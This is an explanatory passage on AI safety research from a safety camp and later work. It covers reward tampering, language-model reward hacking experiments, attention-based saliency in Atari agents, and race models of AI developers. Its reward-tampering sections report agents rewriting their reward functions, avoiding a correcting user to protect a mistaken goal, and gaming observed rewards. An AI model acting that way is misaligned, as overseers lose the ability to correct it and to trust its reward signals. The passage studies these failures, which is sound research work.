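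They distinguished between tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information it receives. Their definitions partly solve the camp team's problem with useful self-correction, because a change counts as tampering only if it breaks conditions that the designer relied on. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, but this isn't tampering if the change stays within the range the designer intended. But nobody can identify tampering without knowing what the designer intended.

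Everitt and colleagues illustrated the first problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change how much each object is worth. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both objects valuable and collects everything.

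Their first solution is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. A cleaning robot that works this way has no reason to rewrite its scoring rule, because the room would still be dirty by the current rule. But such an agent might also resist correction. In the example, an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour avoids the user to protect its current, mistaken one. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change neither avoids the user nor tampers.

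For tampering with observations, they developed Hibbard's idea of basing reward on beliefs. This approach works if the agent has no reason to change the model that produces its beliefs, and if the reward function can correctly determine from those beliefs whether the agent has done the task. They left it to future work to turn these designs into practical algorithms and test them.

Everitt and colleagues also pointed out a limit of the diagrams both teams used. If no chain of arrows leads from a part to the reward, the agent has no incentive to change that part for the sake of reward. But a chain only means the agent might have an incentive. For instance, an agent whose reward is already at its maximum everywhere gains nothing by tampering.

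### Tests on systems that learn

The AIXIjs agents had an accurate model of how their grid worked and used it to plan a route to the tile. More recent experiments, several of them using language models, test whether systems learn through training to tamper with their reward.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. The self-grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On summarisation, self-grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. So more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounted for the rest. Llama's summaries also got worse, scoring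 about 0.05 compared with 0.20 for a version that never graded itself.

These models did not have to discover a way into their reward mechanism, because the experimenters had asked them to write the reward themselves. Similarly, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let a model alter the program that scored its answers, to make cheating easy to study. The paper does not treat this setup as typical of real systems, where developers can more simply restrict the model's access.

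Denison and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task without being trained to. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1% of cases, and only after an artificial training sequence that might never arise naturally. But further training against gaming did not eliminate this behavior.

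In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the tomato-watering test. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points on the reward it could observe but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real watering, a gap consistent with exploiting the misleading tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the task or the reward, so some models may have stepped on the tile without understanding it. In another test, a model appeared to accept being switched off only because it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

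In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) returned to simple grid worlds, with agents that learn by trial and error. Besides the reward for finishing a task, the agents earned up to 0.75 points per attempt for relieving artificial "needs", such as exploring and picking up objects. Some could also press a button that reset the needs at once. In a task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

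Unlike the agents in AIXIjs, these agents had no good reason to give up the task. Metoyer calculated that an agent could press the button once or twice, still finish, and earn at least 1.46 points, about twice the maximum possible without finishing. Even after training, the agents chose their actions almost at random, so they may have failed to learn rather than learned to prefer the button. A penalty of 0.1 points per press was enough for every run to succeed.

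Metoyer, Africa and Ting all cited the Ávila paper. Its three authors do not seem to have published together again, and there is much less public information about their later careers than about the debate team's.

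## Two further projects: attention in game-playing agents and competition between AI developers

An agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason. The CoinRun agent, for example, always ran to the right, so it looked competent as long as the coin was there. At Ávila, a team of Dmitry Nikulin, Sebastian Kosch, Fabian Steuer and Hoagy Cunningham looked for a way to notice such mistakes earlier by showing which parts of the screen a game-playing agent relies on. Steuer, one of the camp's organisers, had worked on a related project at the Prague camp to visualise what such agents learn.

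### Why saliency maps blur

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a neural network's output. If a network labels a photograph of a dog in a meadow "dog", the map should highlight the dog. If it highlights the grass, the network may only have learned that dogs often appear in meadows.

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues published their work as an interactive online article. They saw two problems with using these maps on game-playing agents. The maps are often blurry or noisy. They also show separate places on the screen, while a good move usually depends on how things relate, such as where the ball is relative to the paddle.

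The team started from a 2018 design by Yang and colleagues that added two attention layers to an agent that played Atari games. An attention layer gives each location a weight, and the part of the network that chooses the action receives information mainly from the heavily weighted locations. Researchers can read these weights directly while the agent plays.

But the attention weights apply to the cells of a coarse grid, not to single pixels, because earlier layers have already condensed the screen. Each cell summarises a patch of the screen. If the agent spreads its attention over many cells, their patches together cover the whole screen and the map is useless. Yang and colleagues drew only the patch for the cell with the highest weight. This patch tended to be near something important, such as the ball in Breakout, but the picture was crude.

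### A penalty for spreading attention

The camp team instead changed the training by adding a term to the loss, the number a network is trained to reduce. The term was λ times the entropy of the final attention layer. Entropy measures how spread out the attention is. If pᵢ is the share of attention on location i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Attention spread evenly over four locations has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. The entropy falls to about 0.17 if one location has 97% of the attention and the others have 1% each, and to zero if one location has all of it. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the entropy in the loss. At λ = 0.0005, going from the even spread to the 97% case lowers the loss by only about 0.0006.

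The team expected that if λ was too large, the entropy penalty would stop agents from relating distant objects to each other. An agent that divides its attention equally between the ball and the paddle has an entropy of 0.69, and can reach zero only by ignoring one of them. The penalty favours attending to a small number of locations regardless of the distance between them, so two neighbouring locations count the same as two in opposite corners.

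To find a safe value of λ, the team rebuilt the agent and trained it on six Atari games for 10 million frames with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. At λ = 0.0005, the penalty noticeably changed the attention maps, and the agents learned as fast as without it. In some cases their performance improved.

All of these agents had attention layers, including those trained with λ = 0. The result suggests that the penalty reduces performance only slightly, but it does not show how much the attention layers themselves affect performance.

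### Did BeamRider only need more time?

None of the agents did well at BeamRider, a space shooting game, with or without the penalty. The team thought they had stopped training too early, because the inventors of PPO had reported that learning in BeamRider begins only after about 10 million frames.

A later paper allows a check. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, trained the Yang design with PPO for 50 million steps, at least five times as long as the camp team had. They compared it with a plain network and with an attention layer of their own, training five agents of each kind per game and testing each agent 8,192 times. The average scores were:

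| Game | Plain network | Yang design | Samsung group's attention design |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 583 | 6,634 |
| Breakout | 618 | 605 | 624 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 3,851 | 5,094 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,943 | 5,421 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,670 | 2,440 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,562 | 9,359 |

On BeamRider, the Yang design scored about a twelfth as much as the plain network, so more training would probably not have fixed the camp team's poor scores. Stopping at 10 million frames may have been enough to cause them, but the architecture seems to have been a problem too. This is somewhat uncertain because the two groups built their own versions of the design.

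The Samsung group's version of attention nearly matched the plain network, so attention in general did not cause the problem. It is less clear which part of the Yang design did. Unlike the Samsung group's design, it normalises its attention weights, but adding normalisation to the Samsung design barely changed its BeamRider score (6,584). The differences in most of the other games are small compared with the variation between runs. For instance, the Space Invaders average of 9,359 has a spread of ±13,230.

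Nikulin and colleagues did this work at the Samsung AI Center in Moscow. Their paper does not mention the camp and has no acknowledgements, so it does not count as a camp output. It even suggests an entropy penalty for future research, although Nikulin's camp team had tested one three months earlier.

The Samsung group tried another way to reduce blur, a network in which each cell covers a smaller patch of the screen, and its maps were much crisper. In Seaquest, attention moved to the submarine's oxygen gauge as the air ran low, and the agent then surfaced. But this network played worse, scoring 866 on BeamRider. The group also compared its maps with the eye movements of human players. All of the designs matched human gaze better than chance, and none was clearly best. The match is encouraging, but an agent may not rely on the same things as a person looking at the same spot.

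### From a heatmap to a tree

The camp team used its sharper attention maps to build a tree showing how simple features combine into the ones that influenced the agent's action. A program picks one or a few peaks in the attention layer, finds the strongest contributing features in the layer below, and repeats the search for each of those features, layer by layer. The online article lets readers explore four branches for a single frame of Breakout.

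For comparison, the team made ordinary heatmaps with three existing methods. Two of them, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, combine results from many noisy copies of an image. They gave sharper maps than the simplest method, but the advantage shrank with more copies, which suggests that much of the apparent detail was noise.

The comparison is not quite fair to the heatmaps, because the team made them from an agent trained without the entropy penalty. The tree also follows only the strongest contributions, so it could miss many weak ones that matter together. The team did not test whether the tree helped anyone predict or correct an agent's behaviour. A good test would be to give people an agent with a known fault, like the one in CoinRun, and see whether they could use the tree to find it.

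### Modeling Cooperation

Jonas Müller, Miles Tidmarsh and Vasily Kuznetsov wanted to understand how competition between AI developers affects safety. The output register lists software from their team, Modeling Cooperation, but describes it only as an implementation of "their formal mathematical model". It gives no details of the model and lists no paper.

Tidmarsh writes on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, that he co-founded Modeling Cooperation "following AI Safety Camp 3". So the camp seems to have produced a first program and a group that wanted to continue the work. Two better-documented projects came later and involved other people, and it is unclear how much either drew on the original software.

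*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extreme profits. Müller was the only author from the camp team, but the paper thanks Tidmarsh and Kuznetsov for their time on the group's research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the work on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

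### Can sharing the prize make a race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020, mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added it to a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, to see whether it would also reduce the temptation to cut corners.

In that model, each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything the firms value. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A quantity called enmity measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the firm.

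Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.8 to the rival, compared with 0.5 for losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity. The rival could then win only by lowering its safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth no more than the 0.2 it gets from losing (half of 0.4). With the leader's safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

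Now suppose both firms have pledged 75% of the prize to causes they like fairly well, and that they consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose full safety, because the rival would now get 0.73 from losing safely and only about 0.68 from winning with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.85, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.73. Both give up some profit but gain more from avoiding disaster.

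Bova and colleagues also considered clauses that firms sign before they know who is ahead. In their main example, with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the formula gives a disaster risk of about 23%. Pledging to donate the whole prize removes the risk, and both firms benefit if they see donations as at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause is more attractive in more dangerous races. With five firms, the risk is about 45%, and the firms would gain from signing even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory.

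This requires a lot of cooperation, because in the model the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. They concluded that firms would have no reason to back out once they learned who was ahead, but that seems inconsistent with their own formulas. In the two-firm example, the leader is far enough ahead about 56% of the time to choose full safety even without the clause. Such a leader would prefer no clause, because it gains no safety from it and still has to give up its profits.

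The model also assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) allowed for luck in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft that relies partly on Modeling Cooperation's notes. Under most of the conditions they studied, races were less dangerous when a small lead mattered less. Letting firms know each other's capabilities could then make the race safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had found that it often made the race more dangerous.

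### When cheaper safety does not lower risk

In August 2022 the group released a web app that lets users compare two scenarios in a race between AI developers. It is based on a model by the political scientist Robert Trager, with Bova and three others. In the announcement, Modeling Cooperation imagined that researchers had found a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and had told every company about it, but that some years later the systems in use were as risky as before. The group attributed this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that uses the improvement to build something more powerful can overtake one that does not.

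The announcement makes the case with diagrams, but a small calculation shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Suppose two developers each choose a level of performance. Their chances of winning are proportional to performance, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. The risk that the winner's system causes a disaster is also proportional to its performance, and is one in three at a performance of 100. If both developers choose 100, neither can gain by changing its level alone. Each has a 50% chance of winning and a two-thirds chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its chance of success is 33%.

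A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. If both developers stayed at 100, the risk would fall to 17% and each would have a 42% chance of success. But a developer that moved to 150 while its rival stayed at 100 would win 60% of the time with a 25% risk, giving it a 45% chance of success. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep raising performance until they reach 200. Their systems are then more powerful, but the risk is back to one in three and each developer's chance of success is back to 33%.

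If a technical limit of 150 kept developers from going that far, both would stop there and the risk would fall to 25%. Modeling Cooperation called such a limit a performance boundary. The group concluded that, with this limit, safety breakthroughs may help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can and cannot turn the improvement into more speed. The group also noted that a breakthrough could increase total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considered highly unlikely to hold in practice.

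Later models have similar features. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager also worked on, the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar result of competition and focuses on estimating its size. It also describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk prevents one.

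Evidence about how people behave is harder to find. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended much more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their attitude to it. This supports the idea that competition leads developers to cut corners. It gives less support to risk compensation, which requires developers to notice and respond to a fall in risk. If companies behave like these players, cheaper safety measures might help more than the web app suggests. However, a company with a large research staff may calculate more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

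### What the members of both teams did next

Modeling Cooperation is probably no longer active. The only comment on its Effective Altruism Forum profile is about the 2022 web app, and no later publication by the group has turned up. But the group has not announced that it has closed, and an undated funding request from CaML, Tidmarsh's current organisation, describes Modeling Cooperation's work in the present tense.

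CaML, short for Compassion in Machine Learning, tries to make AI systems more considerate towards animals and other non-humans. According to CaML's *Who We Are*, Tidmarsh was a research economist at Australia's Productivity Commission before co-founding Modeling Cooperation, CaML and CAIRE, which worked on AI safety education. Müller sits on CaML's advisory board.

In March 2026, Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported that training a language model on a small number of artificial documents improved its reasoning about animal welfare. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a similar model trained on instructions and responses. They developed the test themselves, so results on someone else's test would be more convincing. Kuznetsov's later career is unclear.

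Of the attention team, Cunningham has become the best known in AI safety. As a MATS fellow, he was the first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues), which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. MATS counts 1,062 citations of the paper. He later co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The method differs from the one his team used at Ávila, but both are meant to make a network easier to understand by keeping only a few things active at once.

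Nikulin's GitHub profile, dniku, lists his location as London and includes the code for the Samsung paper. Kosch co-founded a software company in 2016, and some of Canada's largest medical residency programmes now use its tools. He also designed the typeface Crimson. Steuer seems to have left no public account of his later work.
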